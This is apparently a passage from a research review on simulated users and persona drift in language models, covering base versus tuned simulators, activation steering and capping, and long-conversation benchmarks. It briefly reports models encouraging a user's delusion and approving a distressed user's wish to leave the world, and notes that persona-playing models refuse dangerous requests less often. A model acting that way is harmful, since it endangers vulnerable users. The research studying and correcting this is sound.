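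Selection does not always help. On MultiWOZ, the tandem scored 0.87 with Mistral proposing but 0.40 with the Qwen3 base model, which scored 0.71 on its own. Kang and colleagues conclude that tandem models have the best overall accuracy and diversity, but the base models alone were more diverse by Vendi score on all five collections. They also did not count stray replies with and without the selecting model, so it is unclear how well the method reduces them, as it was designed to do.

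### Models trained to write as users

Another option is to train a model specifically to write the human side of a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used 343,951 WildChat conversations to train two Llama base models this way. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, without the details, and the models learned to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far. They also learned to end the conversation when the user would. The larger model, UserLM-8b, has 8 billion parameters.

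For comparison, Naous and colleagues prompted ordinary assistants to act as users. They mentioned typos, imperfect punctuation and laziness in the prompt, and told the models to spread information over several messages. The prompt did little to hide the assistant voice. On average, Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, gave opening messages from real users a 90% chance of being human, those from UserLM-8b 80%, and those from the prompted assistants at most about 3%.

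Prompted assistants also gave up the user's role quickly. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer in 61% of 2,000 cases, while UserLM-8b did so in 6%. Naous and colleagues count answering as a return to the assistant's role, but the test has no human comparison, and a real person might also guess. In another test, the assistant suggested a different topic. GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time, and UserLM-8b did so 95% of the time.

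In tests by Naous and colleagues, stronger assistants were not reliably better simulated users. The paper concludes that better assistants make worse simulators, but two pairs of models are not enough to establish that. GPT-4o was far worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at staying in the user's role (39% against 80%) and keeping to its question (71% against 89%), and it almost never ended a conversation. However, it did better on the other three of the six measures, including the variety of its opening messages. Results for the two sizes of tuned Llama were also mixed.

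In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues interpret the lower figure as the more realistic estimate. Success fell from 85% to 46% in mathematics, but only from 70% to 63% in programming. The mathematics problems could not be solved reliably without every piece of information, and UserLM-8b revealed only 77% of it, against 97% for GPT-4o as the user.

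Real users leave things out too, but no people attempted these tasks, so it is unknown whether they would omit as much. Part of the effect may come from the set-up. Unfiltered replies from UserLM-8b were not good enough for the experiment, so Naous and colleagues discarded any message that exceeded 25 words or repeated an earlier one, and prevented messages from starting with "I", "You" or "Here". The length limit alone makes it harder to state a problem in full. In 44% of conversations, UserLM-8b also added a demand not in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Such demands are close to off-topic content because nothing in the assigned goal gives a reason for them, although people also think of new requirements as they go along.

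### Better assistants from more realistic users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with more realistic simulated users makes an assistant serve people better. They trained copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulated user. All the simulated users were versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Some were only prompted to role-play a user, while another was trained further on the messages of real WildChat users. Model judges scored the training conversations, and the assistants learned from the scores.

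Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat-based user to the original assistant 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with a role-played user 57.3% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-played user to the original 50.6% of the time, which was not a detectable improvement.

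Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a benchmark of real requests in which model judges check each response against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with the simplest role-played user beat the original in 55.4% of comparisons. Adding persona descriptions such as "Be Impatient" raised this to 61.3%, and using the WildChat-based user raised it to 68.4%. Using a larger model for the role-played user did not significantly improve the result, but using a larger model for the WildChat-based user raised the figure to 75.0%. WildBench comes from the same source as the WildChat-based user's training data, which may have favoured that user, but the study with human participants had a similar result.

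The successful simulated user was an instruction-tuned model trained further on real users' messages, so researchers can get a benefit without going back to a base model. It is less clear which part of the realism helped, because the WildChat-based users differed from the role-played ones in style and in behaviours such as withholding information.

### Is post-training the cause?

Kang and colleagues' pairs are a good way to isolate the effect of post-training, but the two models in each pair got different prompts. The base model received a bare transcript ending with the next speaker's label, while the tuned model received the transcript with an instruction to continue as the user and write nothing else. Some of the difference in their replies could therefore come from the instruction. Giving the tuned model the bare transcript as well would have separated the effect of the instruction from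 that of post-training. There is reason to expect that its replies would have changed, since Marks and colleagues got Claude to write much like a base model by leaving out the usual chat formatting.

The tuned Qwen3 models may have very high perplexity on people's replies for a similar reason. These models normally write out some reasoning before they answer, so they could assign a low probability to a human reply that starts immediately, whatever it says.

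Whether a base model predicts users' messages better than its tuned version depends on the set-up. On WildChat, Naous and colleagues measured a perplexity of 48.1 for a Llama base model with 8 billion parameters and 21.4 for its tuned version (lower is better). Kang and colleagues, using a slightly newer Llama of the same size, found 4.3 for the base model and 5.3 for the tuned one. Naous and colleagues included opening messages, for which the model had only a summary of the user's goal, while Kang and colleagues tested later turns, when the model had some of the person's writing. Base models probably do badly when they have only a description to follow, which is what a persona prompt usually provides, and well when they have a person's words to continue.

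The best evidence that post-training affects style comes from an experiment in which the prompts were the same. Naous and colleagues repeated their user training with the same conversations, but started from instruction-tuned versions of the same two Llama models. Pangram gave messages from the resulting 8-billion-parameter model a 57% chance of being human, compared with 80% for the one that started as a base model. The figures for the smaller models were 54% and 79%. Training on hundreds of thousands of real conversations had not fully removed the assistant's manner of writing, even though the models that started as assistants stayed in the user's role about as well as the others and kept to the user's question somewhat better.

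Predicting one turn is also easier than keeping up a persona. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, people wrote all the earlier turns, so a model never had to build on its own mistakes. A model playing a bank manager has to continue from its own previous answers, and a base model that predicts any single turn well might still drift out of the persona by the fifteenth turn.

Kang's dissertation includes a test with assigned personas. Each model received a life story matched to the demographics of a real survey respondent and answered questions from a Pew Research Center survey. Kang then measured how far the simulated answers would have to shift to match the distribution of the real ones. The distance was 0.227 for the Llama-3-70B base model and 0.413 for its tuned version. For Mixtral-8x22B, it was 0.247 and 0.472. The advantage of base models thus extends to a persona's opinions, at least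 when the persona is given as a long first-person story. But the answers were chosen from a list, so they could not contain slang or an assistant's typical phrasing.

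## Measurements inside the model

Comparing the replies of base and tuned models shows that post-training changes how a model speaks, but it does not show what changes inside the model. For every token, the model computes a list of several thousand numbers, its internal state, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers before it chooses the next token. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can record this state and alter it while the model is writing.

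### Finding a direction and testing it

A state of only two numbers is enough to show the method. Suppose a model answers one question about pensions and one about the weather, first as a formal speaker and then as a casual one. A researcher records the average state during each answer:

| Question | Formal answer | Casual answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension | (4, 6) | (1, 2) | (3, 4) |
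| Weather | (6, 4) | (3, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Average | (5, 5) | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |

The topic also affects the state, but it affects the formal and casual answers equally, so subtraction removes it. The difference, (3, 4), is an activation direction for formality. Real pairs never match this neatly, so researchers average over hundreds or thousands of answers.

Researchers can then use the direction to score new answers. Dividing it by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). An answer with the state (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, which is its projection onto the direction. The average formal answer scores 7 and the average casual one 2, so this answer is slightly closer to the formal average.

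Such a score may correlate with formality even if the direction has no effect on it. Steering tests for an effect by adding a multiple of the direction to the model's state while it writes. Adding half of (3, 4) to the casual state (2, 1) gives (3.5, 3), which raises the score from 2 to 4.5. If the words also become more formal, and subtracting the direction makes them more casual, the direction has a causal effect on register. A careful experiment also tries random directions of the same size, because any large change to the state can garble the text, and a judge might mistake garbled text for casual text.

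### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used this method to find out how models represent characters. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, including a gamer, a consultant, a ghost and a hive, with five different prompts per role. Under each prompt, it answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A model judge sorted the answers by how fully they adopted the role, and the researchers averaged the model's internal states over the accepted answers to get a vector for each role.

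The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors differ most. The first component was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay towards one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants towards the other. When the models answered as themselves, their average state was almost at the consultants' end. On the other main components, it was closer to the middle.

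For their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction they call the Assistant Axis. It is the average state of the default assistant minus the average over all fully played roles. Its cosine similarity to the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

They repeated the process with 240 character traits. Flippant and irreverent were among the five traits least similar to the default assistant in both Qwen and Llama. Qwen's list also included goofy, and Llama's included sarcastic and edgy. The traits at the far end of the axis are slightly different, because the axis contrasts the assistant with an average of all the roles. In Qwen, they include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. A low score on the axis could therefore reflect either flippancy or ornate prose.

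The axis is also a poor test of whether a simulated bank manager is in character. Calm and methodical are among the traits closest to Gemma's default assistant, and they would also suit a bank manager, so the score might hardly change if the model reverted to the assistant persona.

A direction for informality would be more useful, and Gemma has something like one. Its second component runs from chefs, bartenders and podcasters to theorists, summarisers and perfectionists. Lu and colleagues labelled it informal to systematic by looking at the roles, and did not test the label by steering. In Qwen and Llama, the second component instead separates swarms and hives from individuals such as teenagers and procrastinators. Their closest equivalent to Gemma's informality component is the third component of the trait vectors, which runs from accessible to erudite. In Llama, "casual" and "chill" are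 at one end and "technical" is at the other.

Register therefore seems to vary along measurable directions, but it is not the main way these models distinguish characters. The role components also explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' states during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax, and syntax is part of register.

### Before post-training

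Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, giving it the tuned model's role-played answers to read. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to those of the tuned model. The informal end of the second component was less stable than 0.87 suggests, since only one of its five most typical roles, "amateur", appeared in both versions. Because both models read the same text, the result shows that a base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them, but does not show that it would speak as them.

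Steering gives more direct evidence. The researchers took the Assistant Axis from tuned versions of Gemma and Llama and added it to the states of the corresponding base models. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the assistant, they more often described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. They described a religious purpose less often.

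The direction therefore had a meaning even in models that had not been trained as assistants. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training builds the assistant mainly from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and adds other associations, such as being an AI. This fits the theory that post-training narrows a mixture of speakers, and it may explain why the assistant sounds like a counsellor or consultant.

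### Pushing a model away from the assistant

If the assistant voice interferes with a role, steering the model away from that voice should help it adopt the role. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 roles that resemble the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Steering made all three models more likely to answer fully in character. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named its developer, Alibaba, but with steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

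The new voice did not always sound like an ordinary person. As a secretary, the steered Qwen called itself Evelyn Carter but still offered help, now in old-fashioned English: "How may I assist you this day?" Stronger steering produced mystical prose in all three models. Llama, as a planner, talked about the tapestry of tomorrow and called itself Ka'zion.

One likely reason is that the axis points away from the assistant and towards an average of hundreds of roles, many of them fantastical. Steering a simulated bank manager in this direction might stop him from explaining fixed increases, but he could become theatrical before he sounded like a retired banker.

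### Conversations that cause drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per subject. In all three models, the default assistant drifted in therapy and philosophy conversations. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular literary voices.

The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model close to the assistant persona, while emotional confessions and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away.

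These results are hard to reconcile with the view that drift is a steady loss over time. If the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, it could return to the assistant voice as soon as the user asks a practical question. But users' messages also depend on what came before, so the analysis does not fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation.

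These conversations did not include assigned personas. If the pattern also holds for them, interviewers may cause some of the faults they complain about by asking for explanations, the kind of message that kept these models close to the assistant persona. An example is asking a simulated bank manager how fixed increases work.

### Capping activations

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep a model from drifting, with a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum for the projection:

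h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the state, v is the direction scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the minimum. The formula changes the state only if its projection is below τ, adding just enough of the direction to reach τ. In the two-number example, with a minimum of 4, the casual state (2, 1) has a projection of 2 and becomes (3.2, 2.6), which has a projection of 4. The formal state (5, 5) stays as it is, whereas ordinary steering would shift both states.

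The researchers set the minimum close to the default assistant's average and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

They then replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, a user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of machine consciousness, and Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen was more cautious and did not encourage the delusion. In another, Llama had approved of a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it treated the message as a sign of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays covered a few selected conversations and kept the user's messages unchanged, so they show that capping can prevent particular bad answers, but not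 how often it would.

Capping in this form would not help a model play a bank manager, because it keeps the model close to the assistant's voice, which the manager should avoid. Lu and colleagues mention that replacing min with max in the formula sets an upper limit instead. An upper limit on the Assistant Axis might keep the manager from turning into an assistant, but it would not make the model speak like a banker.

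A minimum chosen in one language may also be wrong for another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from the same Qwen model in 31 languages, using machine-translated prompts. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the original, but for the other languages the similarity to English ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation explains little of the gap. In all 30 other languages, the default assistant's average state was below the minimum set in English, so capping would alter ordinary answers that had not drifted.

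### A direction for the user's role

The Assistant Axis contrasts one character with hundreds, but for simulated users the contrast between the two sides of a conversation is more relevant. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this contrast in Qwen 3.5 9B, using 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, balanced across 24 topics. For each conversation, the model wrote one short reflection from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's. A model judge discarded reflections that did not represent the assigned side.

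The user role vector is the average difference between the states at the first token of each reflection:

v = (1/|D|) Σ [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

The sum covers every conversation d in the set D. Both reflections are about the same conversation, so the topic cancels out, as it did in the pension and weather example. Jeong and colleagues used reflections because a tuned model tends to speak as the assistant even when it plays a user. The reflections seem not to avoid this problem entirely. In the one full example they print, the user's reflection on a graduation message is as polished as the assistant's, so the contrast may reflect whose perspective the model takes more than how people write.

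Steering with the vector still changed how the model wrote. The model wrote requests for 100 tasks, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, with no instruction to sound like a user. A model judge scored each request from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how little information it gave at once. The average was 1.51 without steering and 3.76 when the vector was added at 30% of the internal state's length, though repeat runs with the same steering averaged about 3.4. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the average to 1.05.

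The furniture request did not become slangy. The unsteered version listed everything the assistant should do, while the steered version contained a greeting and the question "Could you please guide me through the process?" Some of the gain in brevity may come from copying, because steered requests reused more of the task description's wording.

Thirty people rated a sample of the requests, and their average rating rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 with the strongest steering. Their ratings correlated well with the judge's overall (0.80) but less well on informality (0.44). With the strongest steering, the judge's average informality score was 3.66 in the main experiment but 1.50 in the sample that people rated. People gave that same sample an average of 3.32 for informality. The human ratings support a real change in manner, but the judge's informality scores are too unreliable to measure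 its size.

Jeong and colleagues also had the model play a confused student in mathematics tutoring and compared it with real students. Strong steering made its writing somewhat more like the students' (similarity rose from 2.10 to 2.33 out of 5) but did not improve its behaviour. The table shows how many messages contained each of four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Real students | Model, unsteered | Model, strongly steered |
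|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

The steered model's figures average 17.9 percentage points above the real students'. Jeong and colleagues describe this as an exaggeration of the behaviour the model was told to show, and a student who doubts and errs this often is close to a caricature. But the unsteered model's figures were already about 7 points too high on average, mainly because it asked twice as many questions as the students, and steering barely changed how many it asked. Steering made doubt and mistakes too common, but it brought misunderstanding, which had been far too rare, to a nearly realistic level.

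Steering also weakened individual personas. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, strong steering lowered the overall similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20, and features such as punctuation and formality of vocabulary became less distinct. The vector represents users in general, who tend to be brief and casual, so adding it while the model plays a formal bank manager would probably make the portrayal less accurate.

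The same vector can measure a simulated user without changing it. In 95 longer conversations, the model's projection onto the user direction fell over time for every kind of prompt. Prompts with demographic facts produced the highest average projection but also the sharpest decline. The overall decline is consistent with simulated users gradually returning to the assistant voice.

But a model can have a low projection and still be in character. Prompts that described a writing style gave lower average projections than prompts with only a goal, and the published example of such a style description specifies numbered lists, correct capitalisation and a polite, formal tone. Both a simulator that followed it perfectly and the bank manager might look less like a user by this measure.

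### Features for slang

*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) is the most direct study of informal language inside a model. It tests whether Gemma-2-9B-IT represents slang as a general manner of speaking or as separate facts about particular words. The study compares slang and literal uses of the same words, because a comparison of slang sentences with formal ones would also reflect differences in vocabulary. "Fire", for example, can describe a good film or the burning of London. The data contain 8,621 human-written uses of such words in English, Hebrew and Russian.

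The model's states were examined with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild each state as a sum of a few directions from a set of 131,072. Each direction is called a feature. Because only a few features are active at once, many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

Kialy and colleagues measured how much more often each feature was active on slang uses than on literal ones. One feature was active on 59.9% of English slang tokens and 7.8% of literal ones. The researchers then listed the 100 features with the largest differences in each of the three languages. Nine features appeared on all three lists at an earlier layer and ten at a later one. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists shared fewer than one feature on average and never more than seven.

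Most features were specific to one language, and none detected all slang. When one of the features shared across languages was active, the text was slang 97% of the time, but that feature detected only 24% of the slang. About half of the shared features made informal words such as "dudes", "vibes" and "dope" more likely, while the other half had no obvious theme.

For the steering test, the researchers averaged the ten shared features from the later layer into one direction. The model completed 20 sentence openings in nine languages, including six that were not used to find the features. In those six, the average formality on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.548 with the strongest formal steering and 0.245 with the strongest informal steering. After "Yo, that party was", informal steering produced "LIT last night!", while formal steering produced a plain remark about meeting interesting people.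 About 10% of all completions switched language, usually to English.

Changing random features had almost no effect on formality, so the result depends on which features are changed. However, GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, and its agreement with human ratings was moderate overall (r = 0.62) and much better for English than for Russian.

The features may not represent slang alone. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the slang and literal uses of a word can also differ in topic and emotion. "Sick" is praise when used as slang but literally means ill, so some features may respond partly to enthusiasm. Slang is only one part of informal register, which also includes looser grammar, though steering did change the tone of whole completions.

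*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare a small Gemma model in three situations: when it acted as the default assistant, when it played one of four characters, including a janitor and an English teacher, and when it wrote stories. At the middle of the three layers examined, the role-played characters shared 44 of the selected features with the assistant, while the stories shared seven.

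Strengthening one of the features associated with the assistant made role-played characters keep asking whether they could help, although they kept their own identities. Danilov and colleagues also found separate features for tone, which made text more formal, childlike or gritty. Since identity and tone depend partly on different features, a model could keep a character's history and opinions but lose the character's manner of speech. Marks and colleagues proposed that the assistant's traits might leak into every persona a model plays, and the shared features may be how this happens.

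### Whether the features cause accidental slang

All of these measurements require access to a model's internal states, so they come from open models, which had between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues note that none of their three models was a frontier model. Ding and colleagues observed drift in the answers of 23 frontier models, but answers alone cannot show whether the same directions are involved.

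A more basic problem is that steering shows what a direction can do without showing what it did in a particular case. If a simulated bank manager says "no cap" without any steering, the slang features may have been active, but that would not reveal why the model used slang. The model might have inferred a casual speaker from the context or copied the interviewer, or post-training might have rewarded slang elsewhere. All of these could activate the same features shortly before the model writes the phrase.

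To find the cause, researchers would have to start with accidental slang. They could have a model play the bank manager thousands of times and compare its internal states just before each slang word with those at similar points in answers without slang. If the features that differ cause the slang, suppressing them should remove it without making the manager less dry or guarded. Changing earlier parts of the conversation would show what had activated the features. None of these studies ran such a test. They deliberately pushed models towards slang or a role, or recorded their internal states without counting slips of register.

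## Experiments on how long a persona lasts

Measurements inside a model can show that its voice has changed, but people who run simulations also need to know how long a persona will last. Researchers test this by holding long conversations with a model and comparing its answers at different points. Li and colleagues found that agents drifted from their instructions over eight rounds of conversation. Later the same year, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models in conversations several times as long.

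### Two copies in conversation

Choi and colleagues had two copies of the same model discuss 36 questions that the psychologist Arthur Aron and others wrote in the 1990s to make strangers feel close. The first question is about whom you would like as a dinner guest, and the last is a request for advice on a personal problem. The researchers tested nine models, all now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and seven open models from the Llama, Mixtral and Qwen families. Each model held 20 of these conversations with no persona in its prompt. A program sorted the answers by topic, and the models also filled in psychological questionnaires.

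Larger models drifted more. Model family also affected drift, but no more than size did. The topics suggest that larger models may have drifted more because they invented details of a human life, which left more room for inconsistency than repeating that they were programs. Among the small models, two of the ten main topics were about being an AI, with typical words such as "digital" and "designed". The medium-sized models had no such topic, and theirs included childhood and mothers. The large models' topics included embarrassing moments and affection.

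Choi and colleagues then gave personas to the two models that had drifted most, GPT-4o and the largest Llama. Twenty personas were emotionally sensitive and empathetic, which the researchers expected to make them easy to influence, and twenty were outgoing and goal-oriented. The researchers concluded that assigning a persona may not help a model stay consistent.

The evidence for the finding about size is weak because the group of large models contained only one, the Llama with 405 billion parameters. The design also doesn't separate several possible causes of drift. Aron's questions become more intimate as they go on, so late answers differ from early ones in subject as well as position, and each copy was also reading the other's answers. A questionnaire also records only how a model describes itself, which can stay the same when its way of speaking changes.

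### More than a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, replaced the second model with user messages written in advance, so the user could not pick up the model's style or pass on its own drift. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. The largest open model had 49 billion parameters. Each model also went through the same conversations with no persona, as a baseline.

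There were two kinds of conversation. In persona-directed ones, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In goal-oriented ones, the user sent ordinary requests that people had made to chatbots, such as a four-day itinerary for Lyon or a recipe for shortbread. Each conversation had more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat. Each model went through it twice, with the messages in a different order each time, so a decline can't be explained by harder questions coming last.

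A model judge rated every answer from 1 to 5 on three points: whether it fitted the character's background knowledge, whether it matched the character's style, and whether the model avoided slips such as identifying itself as a language model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points and asked a fixed set of questions at each one. For a conversation of 100 rounds, the cuts would come after 0, 11, 22, 33, 44, 55, 66, 77, 88 and 100 rounds. This let them compare a model's answers to the same question as the conversation grew longer, without running a new conversation for every question.

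All three ratings fell during the conversations, and they fell further in goal-oriented ones. In a personality interview covering five broad traits such as extraversion, the models' scores also moved away from those of the characters and towards those of the same models with no persona, especially in goal-oriented conversations. So the models were reverting to the default assistant, as the theories of post-training and of fading attention both predict. A lack of space does not explain the change, since even the longest conversation filled less than three quarters of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once).

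Answers to the set questions about the character's own background or expertise got worse at about the same rate in both kinds of conversation. Interviewing Lestat about himself for 100 rounds kept him sounding more like Lestat than asking him for recipes did, but it did not better preserve his answers to these questions.

One of the researchers rated 250 answers, and the judge's ratings agreed fairly well with theirs (Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This agreement makes a general decline credible.

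### Better at following instructions, worse at being Lestat

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested the models on requests unrelated to the character, such as converting a decimal number to binary. At first, models with a persona did worse than the baseline, the same models without one. In persona-directed conversations, their answers then improved towards the baseline as the persona faded. In goal-oriented conversations, the quality of their answers rose for a while and then fell. The baseline's quality fell too, so something about a long series of unrelated tasks hurts a model even without a persona.

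Models with a persona became more likely to refuse dangerous requests as the conversation went on, again approaching the baseline. A developer who tracked only helpfulness and safety could therefore mistake the loss of a persona for an improvement.

The trade-off was weaker on a second test, in which a program checks whether an answer meets an exact requirement, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. Models with a persona were less accurate in most rounds, but average accuracy was about 23% to 27% in every condition, and most of the changes over time were not statistically significant. In the first test, a model judge compared each answer with a reference answer. If the judge was biased toward plain explanations, it might have scored a correct binary number lower just because the answer was written in a vampire's voice.

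### Character and memory in companions

People use an AI companion for weeks or months and expect it to keep its personality and remember them. In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, Venkit and colleagues (2026) tested personality and memory separately in an audit called ANCHOR, which comprises 2,008 synthetic conversations with 27 personas and four models. The conversations follow nine interaction schedules and use three memory configurations, according to *RealCompanion* (2026).

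To measure the persona, Venkit and colleagues combined a 102-item questionnaire with judgments of individual turns. They distinguish persona collapse, in which the companion loses its role, boundaries, values or style, from behavioural drift, the gradual or recurrent erosion of these. No model preserved its persona reliably in any configuration, and how much survived depended on the model and the part of the persona. The questionnaire results also differed from the turn-by-turn judgments and changed with the evaluator. This is a reason to be cautious about Choi and colleagues' results, which rely heavily on questionnaires.

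Venkit and colleagues tested the models' memory with 110 questions about how the conversations had developed. The models answered 44.4% correctly on average. On questions about the user's state, they did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. None of the memory settings consistently helped.

A poor memory score is not evidence that an agent has lost its persona's voice. If the retired bank manager forgets that his interviewer was ill last week, but asks after her health in impeccably formal English, he has failed as a companion but is still in character. He could also remember her illness but break character by telling her it was "rough, no cap". Venkit and colleagues argue against combining memory and voice results into a single score because averaging them would hide this difference.

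### Coding assistants after long sessions

In these experiments, the researchers or their models wrote the conversations or borrowed single requests from real ones. The benchmark ContextEcho instead uses whole sessions of real work. Ding and colleagues collected 57 sessions from 29 volunteers who had worked with the programming assistants Claude Code or Codex CLI. Most were software projects, and eight were research or writing. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user messages.

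The experiment tests a default assistant rather than an assigned role, so its results don't measure how long a simulated bank manager stays formal, although the same method would work to test that.

Ding and colleagues question an assistant in the middle of a session by copying the session up to a chosen point, asking a question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language is, then recording the answer and deleting the copy. Asking in the real session would change it, because the question and answer would become part of the context. *ANIMASK* (2026) uses the same method to interview each assigned character in its simulated stories at five points without affecting the plot.

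The 25 questions were about the assistant's identity, experiences, preferences, relationships and view of itself as a programmer. Each followed a sentence asking the model to set the coding aside for a moment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without being told which context had produced it.

The control is a second context made of meaningless filler text, with the same number of characters and the same arrangement of turns as the real session. If a long context alone disturbed the model, both answers would suffer. The drift gap is the average difference between the two scores:

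Δ = (1/|P|) Σ (score after filler − score after the real session)

P is the set of questions and |P| is the number of questions. The example's first row uses the scores from an answer that Ding and colleagues print, in which the model said after the filler that it had no preference but chose Python after the real session. The other rows are invented.

| Question | After filler | After real session | Difference |
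|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite programming language | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Second question | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Third question | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fourth question | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fifth question | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The differences add up to 3, so the gap is 3/5 = 0.6. Nearly all of it comes from the question about Python. The gap would be the same if each of the five answers had lost 0.6 points on average, so it is impossible to tell from the gap alone whether there was one startling answer or a general change of tone.

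### Seventeen models out of 23

Ding and colleagues ran 23 models from ten organisations on one representative session, a Claude Code project with 1,242 messages from the user and 9,643 steps by the agent. Seventeen of the models had a gap of at least 0.30. For five questions asked at one moment in the session, a gap of 0.30 is a total loss of 1.5 points, less than the loss from one answer falling from 3 to 1. Among the models tested at all 12 moments, the average gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning explained which models drifted.

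The main analysis used only the five questions about the assistant as a programmer, which are closest to the work in the session. The full set of 25 questions showed the same pattern, but with smaller gaps for 22 of the 23 models.

All 23 models read a session recorded with Claude Code, which weakens the comparison between developers. For a model from another developer, Claude wrote the assistant's side of the history. If that model answers less like its usual self, it may be imitating Claude's manner rather than drifting in the course of its own work. The 57 sessions together show that the effect is not limited to one project, but they do not remove this problem.

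### Six features of the text

A model judge might have its own idea of what an assistant sounds like, so Ding and colleagues also described each answer with six numbers that a program can calculate. They are the rate of hedging phrases such as "as an AI", the rate of expressive phrases such as "I love", whether the answer commits to a named choice, the number of dashes, the number of paragraph breaks, and the logarithm of the length. The two rates are per 100 characters. These two invented answers are both exactly 50 characters long:

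| Feature | "As an AI, I don't have favourites among languages." | "I love Python—you can see what a fix does at once." |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrases | 4 | 0 |
| Expressive phrases | 0 | 2 |
| Named choice | 0 | 1 |
| Dashes | 0 | 1 |
| Paragraph breaks | 0 | 0 |
| Length (log₁₀) | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Ding and colleagues calculated the features for 600 answers and found the direction along which the answers varied most. This direction accounted for 35% of the variation, and the judge more often scored answers towards one end of it as drifted. So the judge was responding to something visible in the text. But hedging and stated preferences presumably also account for much of the judge's score, so the agreement is weak evidence that these are the right signs of a changed voice.

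Other model judges agreed only moderately with the first on exact scores (a kappa of 0.42), though they ranked the answers in a similar order (a correlation of 0.75), so little should be read into whether a particular model falls just above or just below 0.30. The finding that a large majority of models moved in the same direction is much more reliable.

The change also affected practical output. Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, and checked the reply with a program. Among Anthropic's models, stronger drift sometimes came with more violations of these instructions and longer replies. But when the models continued the original programming task, they made more accurate tool calls with the real session in their context, which Ding and colleagues attributed to the useful information in the session.

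### An inserted exchange

To undo the drift, Ding and colleagues insert a short scripted exchange between the session and the next question. One message reminds the model that it is an assistant, another demonstrates the expected format, and a scripted reply from the model acknowledges each. Inserting this exchange once restored the usual register in nearly all the models tested, and the effect did not detectably fade over the stretch they measured. The drift was evidently not permanent, and the model could still use everything it had learned about the project.

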